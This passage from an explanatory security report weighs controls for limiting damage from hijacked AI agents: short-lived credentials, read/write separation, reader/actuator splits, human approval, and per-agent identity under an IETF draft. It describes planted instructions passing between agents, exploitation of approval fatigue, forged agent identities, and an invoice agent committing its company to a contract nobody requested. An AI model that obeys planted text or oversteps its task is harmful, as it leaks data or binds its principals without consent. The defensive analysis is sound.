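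Short-lived credentials cause little disruption in everyday use if renewal works. If renewal fails, an agent running overnight stops halfway through its task. Older services may not support renewal at all. The NCSC and the joint guidance both recommend short-lived credentials, and on 15 September NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. None of these sources measures how much loss short-lived credentials prevent.

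### Separate read and write access

If an agent can read code but not change it, an attacker cannot use it to plant anything in the company's software. If it cannot delete logs, the attacker cannot use it to hide what they did. Separating read access from write access mostly limits changes, which are often reversible, but it also prevents some of the worst outcomes, such as a harmful update reaching customers. It does not stop someone who steals a read-only token from copying everything the token gives access to.

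Dividing work between agents can limit theft by a steered agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest distinct roles, including a "Reader" and an "Actuator", which takes actions. The reader handles text from strangers but cannot send anything out, so it does not meet all three of Willison's conditions. However, the reader has to pass something to the actuator, and if it can pass free text, that text may include a planted instruction. Passing only fixed fields, such as a ticket number and a priority, is safer but rules out many of the open-ended tasks companies buy agents for.

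The support for this measure comes mostly from reasoning about designs. The measure also needs upkeep because, as OpenAI points out, an update can add a write action to a connector that was read-only when the company approved it.

### Human approval for outgoing actions

Requiring a person to approve messages, payments and published comments can stop data from leaving and money from moving, but it doesn't limit what the agent can read. The requirement also has to cover every way data or money can leave, including public comments like the one in GitLost.

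In the earlier example of 300 employees, if each request produces one message or update, approving them all would take 6,000 decisions a day. If one in 50 goes outside the company, approving only those would take 120 a day. That is far more manageable, but an attacker could still send a fraudulent request to a colleague or plant text for another agent to read.

Goel rates human approval high for security, low for autonomy and high for delay, and warns of approval fatigue. Dartmouth also describes developers who start approving requests without reading them, though neither source measures how often this happens. Dartmouth advises asking for approval each time the agent takes a sensitive action, because an attacker can exploit a saved approval. Both points are sensible, but repeated requests add to fatigue unless the company keeps them rare.

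Approval works only if the reviewer can see what matters, and in IBM's tests of a coding assistant, the reviewer could not. OpenAI recommends showing the reviewer an action's effect and destination. The joint guidance adds that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

### A separate identity for each agent

If ten agents share one key, a company that finds one of them compromised has to replace the key for all ten, and its logs may not show which agent opened a file. If each agent has its own identity, the company can cut off only the compromised one and trace its actions. Separate identities do not prevent theft, but they speed up the response and shorten the list of possible losses. They also add administrative work, because each agent needs an owner, a set of permissions and someone to retire it.

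Carleton (2026), in *Workload Authorization Grant*, explains why companies often skip this work. The person who creates an agent usually has no authority to issue credentials for the services it will use, so every agent ends up sharing one credential. Carleton, who works at Anthropic, proposes that an administrator should tell a service once to trust the platform that hosts the company's agents. After that:

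1. The platform signs a short-lived statement that identifies the agent and its role.
2. The agent presents the statement to the service's authorisation server.
3. The server checks the signature and returns a short-lived access token.

The statement in Carleton's example is valid for five minutes. The server may not issue a longer-lived token for renewal, and the service applies its own rules about what each role may do.

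Carleton's proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It is dated 3 August 2026 and expires on 4 February 2027 unless someone renews it. No working group there had adopted it. Carleton describes most sections as placeholders and says the draft does not represent Anthropic's position. Anthropic's *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026), dated 8 December, calls the proposal an open standard, which here means that anyone may adopt it, although no standards body has approved it. It also announces beta support in two products. According to Anthropic, Datadog and PostHog already accept these credentials in their connectors, CVS Health uses them for internal systems, and the identity company Okta is building support.

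The design has two weaknesses for containment. The August draft leaves open how to stop someone who copies a signed statement from using it before it expires. A service must also accept an agent it has never seen if a trusted platform vouches for it. This makes new agents easy to set up, but an attacker who controlled the platform's signing key could vouch for an agent that does not exist. Attackers do target such keys, and in 2023 they used a stolen Microsoft signing key to open government mail. The joint guidance is stricter and recommends refusing any agent missing from a trusted register.

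Carleton's draft covers only agents that act under their own identity. It builds on *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a July draft that applies existing standards to agents instead of inventing new ones. Its authors include staff of OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Okta. Two other drafts deal with a user's consent, which Carleton leaves out. *AI Agent Authorization* (2026) combines several specifications and includes a record of what the user agreed to. *AAuth* (White, 2025) proposed a way for long-lived agents to ask a user for access, but the May 2025 version has expired because such drafts lapse after six months. These proposals overlap, and a company may need more than one of them.

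NIST has not settled how organisations should identify and authorise AI agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from February, sets out a possible project. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The responsible NIST centre, the NCCoE, still invites comments on its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* and offers no finished guide there. The NCSC's advice of 20 August is also interim, and formal guidance will replace it.

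### Whether ordinary access control is enough

Many of these measures, such as giving each program only the access it needs, replacing exposed keys and keeping logs, are much older than AI agents. The joint guidance states that AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems" and recommends managing them within existing security frameworks. The Drift and Vercel breaches support this view because the attackers in both used valid tokens that gave them more access than the victims would have wanted. Narrowing the tokens' permissions and cancelling them sooner would have reduced the losses without any control designed for AI.

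The same agencies warn that rules designed for people do not always suit agents. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and notices that a subscription is about to lapse. The agent may be allowed to pay that supplier, and the amount may be within its limit, but renewing would commit the company to a contract nobody asked for. OpenAI proposes tying permission to the task and requiring separate approval for a new commitment.

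Companies already separate the right to pay an invoice from the right to sign a contract. This kind of control works well when a company can list in advance what a job involves, as it can for invoices. It works less well for an agent that might be asked on any day to read any project and write to any customer. Permissions broad enough for all of those tasks are also broad enough for a theft, so the company needs either agents with narrower roles or a check on each task.

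Checks on individual tasks are still immature, and tests suggest that detectors often misjudge what a user intended. A company with limited time would do better to start by removing access its agents do not use and practising how to revoke the rest. Task checks are worth adding where an agent must keep broad access, but if they fail, an attacker can still take whatever the agent's permissions allow.
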